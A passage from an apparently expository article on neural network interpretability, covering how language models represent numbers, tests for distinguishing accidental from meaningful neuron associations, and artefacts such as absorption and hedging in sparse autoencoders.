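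They also built a probe from waves. For each candidate number n, it computes the score

the sum, over every wave k, of xₖaₖ sin(ωₖn + φₖ)

where xₖ is the dot product of the activation vector with a learned direction, and aₖ, ωₖ and φₖ are the wave's learned height, frequency and starting point. The probe chooses the number with the highest score. It could read numbers in ordinary text with more than 90% accuracy from most layers of six models. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one layer also worked on most others, so these layers use nearly interchangeable codes. The exceptions were the first and last layers, where information about numbers is spread over many more dimensions and shares them with other information about the text.

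Similar waves alone are weaker evidence of a shared code than they appear. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, but also in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people favour round numbers. They then replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same, and trained a new model. It still developed the waves, but a linear probe could no longer recover a number's last digit.

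A wave can be present in an activation even when the digit can't easily be read from it. Suppose an activation represents a number as its last digit plus B times the number of complete tens. If B is 0.001, numbers ending in 3 all have activations close to 3, and a probe can easily find them. If B is 10, the activation is the number itself, and numbers ending in 3 are scattered among the others. In both cases, the average activation for numbers ending in 3 is exactly 1 higher than for those ending in 2, so the repeating pattern is equally strong.

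Fu and colleagues found this difference in real networks trained on identical text. Reading the last digit from a transformer's embeddings scored 85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger wave of period 10 but scored no better than chance. Model families may therefore share their strongest waves partly because of how often people write each number. The accurate probes are better evidence that the models have learned a usable code.

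A model that represents a number's digits can also represent its size on a scale. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. Differences in the numbers' logarithms explained 55–63% of the variation in these distances, while differences in digit count explained 8–15%. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. Every number above 15 in the set ended in 0, so the experiment could reveal little about whether models represent the last digit on a circle. The logarithmic pattern was weakest in early layers, yet pushing activations along the size direction affected comparisons mainly in those layers.

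### Spelling and value

Text uses digits both for quantities and for labels. For example, 911 can be a number of people or the American emergency telephone number. With labels, it matters which digits two numbers share, not how close their values are.

One way to compare spellings is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Changing 100 to 500 takes one edit, but changing 100 to 99 takes three. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, compared this with a numerical distance based on logarithms:

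d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

For positive numbers, this is 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. To turn both distances into similarities between 0 and 1, they divided each by its largest possible value and subtracted the result from 1:

| Pair | Edits | Similarity in spelling | Similarity in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 99 | 3 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 100 and 500 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

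The researchers then asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They tested how well each measure explained the ratings, separately and together. In two further versions, they wrote the numbers as int(100), programming notation for a whole number, or str(100), notation for a string of characters. The table gives the share of variation explained, averaged over the models:

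| Notation | Value alone | Spelling alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain number | 61% | 21% | 73% |
| int() | 65% | 16% | 72% |
| str() | 41% | 31% | 62% |

With plain numbers, spelling explains about 12 percentage points that value doesn't. The int() notation, which specifies that the digits are a whole number, reduces this by about a third, to about 8 points, while str() raises it to about 21.

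Marjieh and colleagues chose numbers below 1,000 because they understood the models to have a single token for each. If they do, the effect of spelling can't come from shared digit tokens in the prompt. One of the six models, Mixtral, may be an exception, because Mistral 7B, from the same company, splits numbers into digits. But Llama-3.1-8B does have a single token for each of these numbers, and the researchers found both kinds of distance in its activations.

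They trained one probe on layer 25 of this model to predict numerical distance and another to predict edit distance. The numerical-distance probe's predictions correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The edit-distance probe's predictions correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with numerical distance.

Some overlap is inevitable, because numbers with similar values often share their first digits. But the figures for the similarity ratings imply a correlation of only about 0.16 between the two distances themselves. The correlation may be somewhat higher for the numbers up to 500 used in the probe test, but it seems unlikely to explain all the overlap. The two kinds of information are probably mixed in the activations too, at least as far as a linear probe can separate them.

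This mixing is sometimes useful. A model needs to recognise that two telephone numbers differ by one digit, and a question about how "similar" two numbers are could refer to their digits or their values. The association is accidental when the way a number is written affects a decision that should depend only on quantity.

### Can spelling cause a wrong choice?

To find out, Marjieh and colleagues asked the same models to choose between two test tubes. In one example, the target concentration was 785 parts per million, and the tubes held 685 and 791. The right answer is 791, which is 6 away from the target, but 685 differs from 785 by one digit.

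| Model | Wrong choices, three digits | Wrong choices, five digits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.4% |

These models had the highest and lowest error rates of the six. Some models make this mistake often, but the results don't show that spelling is always the cause. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so guessing could largely explain the smaller Llama's result for five digits. A useful control would replace 685 with 694, which is closer to 785 but shares no digits with it. If the model then made fewer mistakes, shared digits would be the likely cause of the extra mistakes with 685.

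The similarity ratings also don't predict which model makes mistakes. For plain numbers, spelling alone explained 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings but only 11% in Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet GPT-4o almost never chose the wrong tube. Spelling can therefore strongly affect a model's answers in one task without causing mistakes in another, perhaps because mentioning a concentration makes clear that the digits are a quantity. Newer models that reason before answering may behave differently, but the study didn't include any.

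### Quantities that belong together

A model can also represent two quantities along similar directions, sometimes because the quantities are related. For instance, a chemical element's atomic number determines its group (its column in the periodic table). In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) found that in the middle layers of Llama models, a probe could read an element's group about equally well whether the prompt asked for the group or the atomic number. In later layers, the probe did worse when the prompt asked for the atomic number. The directions for different properties also overlapped in the middle layers and separated towards the end.

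Researchers tested the geometry by placing the elements on a spiral, with height given by atomic number and angle by group. They used the other elements to predict each element's activation from its position, then inserted the prediction into the model. The model then gave an atomic number within 2 of the correct one for 70% of the elements, compared with 38% for a straight line and 20% for a spiral with shuffled angles. The straight line gave a better overall fit, but the result from shuffling the angles suggests that the model combines atomic number and group in a way that reflects the periodic table.

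Facts about people are less tightly connected. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for directions along which Llama 2's activations varied with a property such as birth year. The model correctly output 1902 as the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper. Pushing the activation further along a birth-year direction changed the answer to 1929, then 1957, then 1968.

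The same changes also affected the answers about when people died. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the strength of the change had an average correlation of 0.84 with the stated birth year and 0.68 with the stated year of death. Answers about death may be right to shift too, since somebody born in 1968 can't have died in 1950. But real relations probably don't explain all of the unintended shifts, because the correlation for the property that the researchers did not intend to change still averaged 0.58 over all pairs of properties, including weakly related ones such as elevation and population. However, the correlation measures how consistently an answer moves in one direction, not how far, so the unintended shifts may have been small.

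In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) compared such overlaps with the real correlations in Wikidata, a public database where a person's birth year has a correlation of 0.98 with the year they started work. A place's population has a correlation of 0.57 with its area and only −0.09 with its elevation.

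In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained to read when people started work predicted their birth years better than a probe trained on birth years. To remove the effect of the real relation, the researchers used partial correlation, which measures how closely A and B are related after allowing for C:

(r(A, B) − r(A, C) × r(B, C)) / √((1 − r(A, C)²)(1 − r(B, C)²))

The work-year probe's readings still had a partial correlation of more than 0.4 with birth year. When two attributes are as closely related as these, a tiny difference between the probe's correlations with them can produce a partial correlation of that size. For example, if a probe's readings had a correlation of 0.90 with birth year and 0.88 with the start of work, the partial correlation with birth year would be 0.40.

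The evidence is clearer for area and population, because they are less closely related. A probe trained on area had a partial correlation of more than 0.4 with population, while a probe trained on population had a partial correlation below 0.3 with area. Takagi and colleagues suggest that models store well-known facts more strongly, and that less familiar ones become mixed with them.

They also conclude that models exaggerate real correlations, because some correlations between probes and other attributes were higher than those in Wikidata. The prompts could also explain this, since the researchers tested the area probe for population on prompts that asked about population. If the probe's direction represents the size of whatever answer the model is preparing, the probe will track population on those prompts even if the model doesn't exaggerate how populous large places are. The question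 in the prompt can't be the only reason for the overlap, because some remained when the prompt contained only the place's name. A more direct test would check whether the model's answers about area and population are more closely correlated than the true values.

### Numbers elsewhere in the prompt

If different quantities share directions, a number in one part of a prompt might affect an answer about something else. Takagi and colleagues tested this by putting other questions and answers before the real question. For instance, the prompt might give areas for Anaheim and Gdynia before asking for the area of Sapporo.

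The models' answers tended to move towards the average of the numbers in the examples, even after allowing for the correct answer. The effect grew with the number of examples in all four models and was stronger in the smaller ones. With eight examples, the average also showed up in the activations at the end of the question. This shift in the activations had less influence on the final answer in the larger models, so these models may have been better at recalling the fact despite the distraction.

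The effect may be only partly accidental. The researchers call the examples irrelevant, and the area of Gdynia doesn't determine the area of Sapporo, but a model that hasn't learned the answer can reasonably use the examples as a hint about the expected range or unit. A stricter test would put numbers of another kind, such as prices or dates, before the question about area. A shift towards those numbers would be hard to justify as a sensible guess.

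### Is there one scale for every quantity?

These effects may arise because a model uses a single scale from small to large for years, areas, populations and every other quantity. Heinzerling and Inui found some support for a partly shared scale. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the size of a push along a property's direction had an average correlation of 0.65 with the model's answers about that property and 0.53 with its answers about other properties. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0.85 and 0.58. The larger model may combine a general scale with more specific directions, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

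Pushing along the population direction also made the model's answers jump. The model originally gave the German town of Zittau a population of 40,000, but stronger pushes changed this to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. These are roughly the populations of China and the world, so the answers seem to jump to figures that are common in text instead of increasing smoothly. Even when pushing along a direction makes an answer larger, equal pushes may not raise it by equal amounts.

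Takagi and colleagues looked for a subspace, a small set of directions, that represented every kind of quantity in the same way, but did not find one. Their method accounted for only one related attribute at a time, so it couldn't fully separate a place's population from its area, elevation and latitude at once.

Yuchi and colleagues found that a linear probe could read the logarithm of a number from Mistral-7B's activations almost perfectly in artificial comparisons, even when the numbers were in different notations. On numbers from real scientific papers, the probe explained only 51% of the variation, with a typical error of about 19% in the number itself. These results would fit several overlapping scales. Numbers in a paper have many roles, and the researchers suggest the model may represent these in different subspaces, which a single linear probe can't capture.

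## How can an accidental association be told from a meaningful one?

An accidental association can still affect what a network does, as Transluce's experiment with the Bible neurons suggests. So when a unit responds to two unrelated things, we need to ask both whether the network uses the association and where the association came from. Most of the usual tests address only the first question.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. At the lowest, the activations contain some information about the feature. At the fifth, changing the feature changes the network's behaviour as the explanation predicts. At the sixth, the explanation also predicts the results of experiments that weren't used to construct it. Examples and probes support claims near the bottom of this scale, and interventions such as ablation can support claims up to the fifth level. The scale doesn't cover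 retraining the network, which tests where an association came from rather than how the network uses it.

### Which inputs activate the unit?

The quickest test is to run many texts through the network and read the ones that activate the unit most. This gives a first guess about what the unit detects, but these texts may not be typical of all the texts that activate it.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* gives an example from a Llama model. News articles that moderately activated neuron 2587 were about business, such as company earnings and share prices. Articles near the top of the neuron's activation range were partly about technology, including chip designers and database software, and those near the bottom were partly about world news. Someone who read only the articles with the highest activations might call it a technology neuron. But those articles were also about company sales and takeovers,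 so the neuron may respond to one property that varies gradually rather than to a mix of separate concepts.

It helps to sample texts from the unit's whole range of activations, including texts that leave it inactive, and then to change one word at a time.

### Can a probe read the concept?

A probe can show that activations contain information about a concept even if no single neuron represents it. But a flexible probe may learn the task from its own training examples, regardless of what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

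Their probes had to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. No rule of English predicts these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

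| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at labelling parts of speech, but the largest one can also memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because it is easier to tell from that layer which word is present.

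*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode the property, but two earlier papers give reasons for caution. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, which makes it a rather unnatural comparison for a language task. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same label in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and low selectivity may only mean that the activations identify words clearly.

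Another control is to run the whole analysis on an untrained network, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. In a version of BERT with random weights, a simple probe could still predict better than chance whether a film review was favourable. An untrained network passes on some information about which words are in the text, which can be enough for a probe to make such predictions.

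Shi and colleagues describe a similar result for chess. Probes on an untrained network scored 0.89 out of 1 at telling whether a player still had the right to castle, which is lost once the king has moved. The number of moves played predicts this well, so the probes didn't need a representation of the board.

Even a probe that passes both controls shows only that the information is there. The network may never use it.

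### What happens when the activation changes?

Ablation tests use directly, but testing thousands of neurons one at a time takes thousands of runs. Gradient attribution estimates the effect of every ablation at once. If a neuron has activation a and y is an output, such as the logit of one token, its attribution is

a × ∂y/∂a

The gradient, ∂y/∂a, is the rate at which y rises when a increases slightly. If that rate stayed the same all the way down to zero, setting the neuron to zero would lower y by exactly this amount. In a real network the rate usually changes, and attribution uses only its value at the starting point. Here are three invented outputs for a neuron whose activation is 2:

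| Output | Gradient at a = 2 | Attribution | Actual fall after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| ReLU(3a − 4) | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − a) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the output reaches zero before the activation does, so attribution overestimates the effect. In the third, the output has already reached its maximum, so attribution misses the neuron's contribution entirely. Attribution is therefore useful for choosing which neurons to ablate, but a neuron with a low score may still affect the output. Multiplying the gradient by a − b gives an estimate of the effect of replacing the activation a with another value b.

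The replacement value matters for ablation too. If a neuron is rarely at zero, the network may react to the unusual input when the neuron is set to zero, rather than to the missing information. Many researchers therefore use the neuron's average activation instead. As with the Bible neurons, the fairest comparison is with ablating other neurons that are about equally active.

A neuron may still matter even if ablating it changes nothing. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1, and the output is "dog" whenever their activations sum to at least 1. Removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and argues that it is common in large networks, where other pathways can compensate for a missing part.

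If ablating a neuron changes the output, the neuron matters, but perhaps for only one of the concepts it responds to. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* compared ablating whole neurons with changing them only when their activation was in the range typical of the target concept. The narrower change reduced unintended damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, or up to 14 in Llama. If a neuron responds to two concepts, one should therefore measure the effect of ablation on each concept separately.

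Activation patching replaces an activation with one recorded from a different input, as Sandoval did with attention heads. It works best when the two inputs differ in only one respect. For the dog-and-aeroplane neuron, one could record its value on a picture of a dog in a field, then insert that value while the network processes a picture of the same field without the dog. If the scores for "dog" and "aeroplane" both rise, this neuron alone doesn't give later layers enough information to distinguish the two. If only the score for "dog" rises, later layers are distinguishing them using something else in the picture, perhaps the field.

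Patching a direction that combines several neurons can give misleading results. Suppose a direction combines two neurons. The first is 1 for a dog and 0 for an aeroplane, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for both, but later layers would respond if it became active. Inserting the dog's component along the direction (0.71, 0.71) into the run for the aeroplane changes the activations from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). This activates the second neuron and changes the output, so the network seems to use this direction to tell dogs from aeroplanes, although the second neuron is normally 0 for both. Patching a single neuron avoids this particular problem, because the inserted value is one the neuron actually had for the dog.

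### Does the association return in another network?

These interventions can show that an association affects the output, but an accident of the starting weights can have the same effect as a regularity in the data. Retraining the network from different random seeds helps to tell the two apart.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activity correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. With so many candidates, the best match can be fairly good by chance, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the other model's neurons within each layer, and subtracted the best correlation from this second search from the original one. They called a neuron universal if the difference averaged more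 than 0.5 over the four other models.

In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%, compared with about 4.2% in the small one. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the medium model's lower share could come from the subtraction, if the best chance match improves faster with model size than the best real match.

The result also depends heavily on the cutoff. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) used a similar measure on the small models and found that 5.7% of neurons were universal at a cutoff of 0.5, but 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. Most neurons were not universal at any of these cutoffs.

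A neuron without a match in a second network isn't necessarily accidental, because that network may represent the same features along different directions. For a neuron with two unrelated triggers, a better test is whether *any* neuron in the second network responds to both.

Nandan and colleagues also report that setting the universal neurons to zero disrupted the model's predictions much more than setting all the others to zero, which changed them very little. If this is right, about 94% of the neurons in GPT-2's MLPs contribute very little to its predictions. I would want to see that replicated before treating a neuron's recurrence across models as a sign of its importance.

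An association that recurs across networks trained from different seeds can still be accidental, because those networks usually share their training text, tokeniser and size. Stevinson and colleagues found overlaps between image classes that recurred in every run even though a narrow layer had forced them. A meaningful association may also fail to recur. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that models from different seeds agree less reliably on rare tokens and content words than on common tokens and function words. A link between two rare words could therefore come from the data and still appear in only some of the networks.

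### Is it one word with several senses?

To measure how much apparent mixing comes from neurons that only detect a word such as "bank", *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, published in April 2026 by Ait Hou and Hwa, compares pairs of sentences of four kinds:

| | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (loans) and "bank" (loans) | "bank" (loans) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" (loans) and "lender" | "bank" (loans) and "violin" |

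The study used 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses, from a collection of text in which people had labelled the sense of each word. Ait Hou and Hwa recorded the activations of the MLP neurons at the word in question. They rescaled each pair of activation vectors to length one and took the dot product as a measure of similarity. From the average similarity S for each kind of pair, they calculated

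R = (S for same word, different sense − S for different word, same sense) / (S for same word, same sense − S for different word, different sense)

If sharing a word adds w to the similarity and sharing a sense adds s, the formula gives R = (w − s)/(w + s). R is 0 if word and sense contribute equally and 1 if only the word contributes. At R = 0.5, the word contributes 75% of the total, three times as much as the sense, so R is not the word's share.

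The word contributed more than the sense in all nine models, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word went from contributing about 6.5 times as much as the sense to about 1.8 times as much. These ratios are approximate because the two contributions don't add up exactly.

Part of the result may arise because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. At "bank" in "the bank of the river", it hasn't yet processed the words that reveal the sense, so a neuron can't use them to distinguish one sense from another. In BERT, which uses the words on both sides, R fell further, to 0.21. But the word still contributed more than the sense, so processing order can't be the whole explanation.

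Some neurons counted as polysemantic are really word detectors. Among pairs of inputs that activated the same polysemantic neuron, about 57% shared a word. All of these inputs contained words with several senses, so the figure for ordinary text is probably lower. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the polysemanticity scores of GPT-2's neurons for word detection, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the neurons counted as polysemantic lost that label. They consider this a lower bound, because the correction covered only the 50 strongest detectors for each word, but it leaves most of the polysemantic neurons unexplained.

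### Removing the word from the activations

Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for directions that represent a word's identity. For each of 62 words, they subtracted the average activation for its synonyms from the average activation for the word itself. They then removed the 20 directions along which these differences varied most from the activations. Those 20 directions are under 1% of the 3,072 dimensions in a GPT-2 layer.

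| | Gap before | Gap after | R before | R after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.119 | 0.047 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.097 | 0.033 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The gap, which is the numerator of R, is the extra similarity from sharing a word instead of a sense. It fell by 61% in GPT-2 and 66% in Pythia-1B. The paper's text gives this reduction as 37–51%, but those figures are for R. Removing 50 directions made the gap slightly negative, so sharing a sense then raised similarity more than sharing a word did.

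The paper is also inconsistent about how the gap narrowed. It reports that in GPT-2, similarity between two senses of a word rose by 0.019 and similarity between synonyms fell by 0.054, which would widen the gap to 0.19. Reversing the signs gives almost exactly the reported gap of 0.047, so the signs are probably wrong. One would also expect the reversed signs if the 20 directions represent word identity.

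Two practical tests used individual neurons instead of these directions. In the first, a classifier used GPT-2's activations to identify which sense of a word a sentence uses. It was 89.8% accurate with the quarter of neurons that best distinguished senses, 88.3% with all neurons and 83.6% with neurons that didn't distinguish them. The second test used ROME, which changes a fact in a model by editing its weights, to try to change the model's predictions for one sense of a word without affecting the other. Restricting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised the selectivity score slightly but consistently, from 0.519 to 0.540. Neither test shows whether removing the 20 directions would help.

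An ablation test on GPT-2 shows why random controls are important. Removing neurons selective for one sense of a word, labelled A, raised the model's prediction error (perplexity) by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on the others. But removing the same number of random neurons lowered the error on the sense-A sentences by 0.64, so the 0.55 increase may not reflect anything specific to the selected neurons. The result for sense B is more convincing, with an increase of 2.62 on its own sentences and 0.10 on the others.

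### A worked test for one neuron

Suppose a neuron in Pythia-14M, a very small language model, fires on "lantern" and on the number 73.

If a neuron seems to respond to both "lantern" and 73, a researcher can test the association by recording the neuron's full range of activations on new sentences. These should include "lantern" in texts about camping, festivals and ships, and 73 as an age, a price and a page number. Adding "lamp", "seventy-three", 72 and 37 varies form and meaning separately, as in the study of word senses. If the neuron fires on 73 only in the collection where somebody first noticed it, the association came from the measurement. If it fires on nearly every two-digit number, "lantern and 73" is too narrow a description, and the researcher needs to explain why the neuron responds to both lanterns and numbers.

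The next step is to count how often "lantern" and 73 appear close together in the training text, and to compare that with the counts for other numbers about as common as 73. A shop catalogue with a product called Lantern 73 could fully explain the association.

The next step is to test whether the association affects the output. Attribution can show which predictions to examine. A researcher can ablate the neuron on sentences with each trigger and compare the results with those of ablating equally active neurons. The researcher can then record the neuron's activation on "lantern" and insert it into a sentence containing 41. If the predictions become more like those that follow 73, later layers fail to distinguish the two signals.

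Finally, one can check whether the association recurs in networks trained with other seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used nine public versions of Pythia-14M with different seeds. One can test whether any neuron in the other eight networks fires on both "lantern" and 73, and do the same for "lantern" and other equally common numbers. If such pairs share a neuron in one network out of ten, chance alone would put "lantern" and 73 together in at most one of the eight networks about 81% of the time, and in seven or more less than once in a million.

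| Test | Points to data | Points to network | Points to tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences | Both triggers still work | Both triggers still work | One trigger fails |
| Training text | Close together unusually often | No closer than similar pairs | Doesn't matter |
| Ablation and patching | Can affect both triggers | Can affect both triggers | No effect on the failed trigger |
| Other seeds | Returns in most networks | Returns about as often as similar pairs | Returns only with the same faulty measurement |

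If the two tokens share a neuron in most networks but rarely appear together in the training text, they may have something less obvious in common, such as the words that usually come before them. The tokeniser, which all nine networks share, is another possible cause. The most direct test is to change the suspected cause and train again. To test the catalogue, one would replace 73 with other numbers wherever it appears near "lantern", leave the rest of the text unchanged and train several new networks. If "lantern" and 73 then share a neuron no more often than similar pairs do, the catalogue was the cause.

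## When does the interpretability tool create the entanglement?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to undo entanglement. They train one on a layer's activations and hope each latent will respond to a single concept, even where every neuron in the layer mixes several. But an SAE is a network with its own loss, and it can sometimes reduce that loss by joining concepts that the original network keeps apart.

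### How a sparse autoencoder learns

An SAE first turns an activation vector h into a list z with one entry per latent:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

It then tries to rebuild h from this list:

ĥ = Dz + c

The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each row of E determines which activations make a latent active, and the matching column of D is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Training sets both tables and the constants b and c to reduce the average of

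‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × the sum of the entries of z

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty of strength λ, like the one in Lecomte et al.'s autoencoder. Without this penalty, an SAE with two latents per neuron could reconstruct everything perfectly by using one latent for each neuron's positive values and the other for its negative values, and researchers would learn nothing new. The penalty makes the SAE reconstruct each activation with little total latent activity, which usually means few active latents. Some newer types limit the number of active latents directly instead of using a penalty. TopK, for example, keeps only the k most active latents for each input.

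SAEs are usually much wider than the layer they describe. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens for each SAE.

Neither term of the loss measures meaning. Researchers hope that the description of the activations that minimises the loss will also use the network's own features, but in some simple cases it doesn't.

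### Why a latent can miss an obvious example

Some concepts are present whenever another one is. For instance, the concept "starts with S" is present whenever the word "short" is. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs can represent such pairs misleadingly, which they call absorption. Shi and colleagues give a small construction that shows why this happens.

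Let w₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and w₂ the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. The activation is w₁ + w₂ for "short", w₁ for any other word that starts with S, and 0 for the remaining words. An SAE with two latents and no constants could simply copy the two directions. But it could also choose any number δ between 0 and 1 and use these:

| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
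|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | w₁ − δw₂ | w₁ |
| Latent 2 | w₂ | w₂ + δw₁ |

At δ = 0, this is the straightforward solution. As δ rises, latent 1 responds less to "short", and latent 2 compensates by adding part of the S direction itself. For "short", latent 1 has an activation of 1 − δ and latent 2 has an activation of 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

This is correct for every δ. For the other S words, only latent 1 is active, and the reconstruction is again correct.

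The penalty does depend on δ. If p₁₁ is the probability of "short" and p₁₀ is the probability of another S word, the average total activity is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

With p₁₁ = 0.3 and p₁₀ = 0.2 (much too high for real words, but easy to work with), it falls from 0.8 at δ = 0 to 0.5 at δ = 1, where latent 1 does not activate on "short", even though "short" starts with S.

Part of this saving comes from the length of latent 2's decoder column, which grows from 1 to 1.41. If we require every column to have length 1, latent 2 needs an activation of 1.41 instead, and the total falls only to 0.62. That is still less than 0.8, so absorption saves activity with or without this restriction.

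Shi and colleagues note that the construction compares only one family of solutions, so it doesn't prove that the best possible SAE absorbs features. But training can find solutions that do. Chanin and colleagues made artificial activations from four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they appeared independently, but when one appeared only alongside another, the latent for the broader feature stopped responding whenever the narrower one was present, as in the construction.

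The same thing happened in Gemma-2-2B. One latent of a public SAE for layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S, and it was active for every S word in a sample prompt except "short". Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction overlapped with a probe for the first letter by only 0.12, about a fifth as much as the S latent's did. But it was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

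To check that this contribution mattered, Shi and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated the latents one at a time. They found that ablating the "short" latent lowered the logit for S by more than 6 relative to the average of the other letters. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. When they first removed the S direction from the "short" latent, ablating that latent no longer had a significant effect.

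The probe shows that Gemma represents the S in "short" much as it does in other words, and the ablation shows that the "short" latent encodes more than the word's meaning. Someone who relied on these latents alone could miss both facts, because the SAE represents the S in "short" differently from the S in other words.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. In some SAEs, the average rate reached about 35% of the words whose first letter the probe identified correctly. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They think these rates are underestimates, because they counted a case only if the main latent was completely silent and one other latent clearly dominated. But they chose their thresholds by inspecting the data, and Shi and colleagues point out that Chanin and colleagues didn't estimate how many of the cases are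 false positives. The tests on language models covered only first letters, so absorption may be more or less common for other concepts.

### Splitting one concept into many

A wider SAE can also replace one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call splitting. This can be harmless. For example, one SAE for Gemma had separate latents for words beginning with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", and either a single latent or a pair could be useful, depending on the question.

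But splitting doesn't always reflect a distinction in the data. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which artificial activations were scattered evenly in all directions around two centres in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features to find. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two at every penalty strength up to about 7. The extra latents can reduce the reconstruction error by fitting the meaningless random scatter around each centre.

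Conversely, an SAE can bundle several concepts into a single latent to keep fewer latents active. *A is for Absorption* cites earlier work that trained a second SAE on the decoder of the first. The second SAE split an "Einstein" latent into parts for "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Because bundling lets the first SAE use one active latent instead of three, we can't infer from the "Einstein" latent that the network has a special link between physics and the letter E.

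### Merging concepts when there are too few latents

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different problem in narrow SAEs, which have fewer latents than there are features. A latent that should represent only one feature often also includes part of a feature that has no latent of its own, because this reduces the average reconstruction error. The paper calls this hedging.

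Suppose a parent feature appears alone with probability 0.3 and together with a child feature with probability 0.1. Their directions are at right angles, and the SAE has a single latent, which uses the same direction to read the activation and to reconstruct it. If that direction matches the parent's exactly, the SAE makes an error of 1 whenever the child is present, so the average error is 0.1.

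Now tilt the latent by an angle θ towards the child. The average error becomes

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The first term is the new error when the parent is alone, and the second is the smaller error when both are present. The total is lowest, at 0.07, when the angle is about 17 degrees. The best latent is therefore (0.96, 0.29), where the first number is the parent's share. It reconstructs neither case perfectly, but its average error is 30% lower than that of the pure latent.

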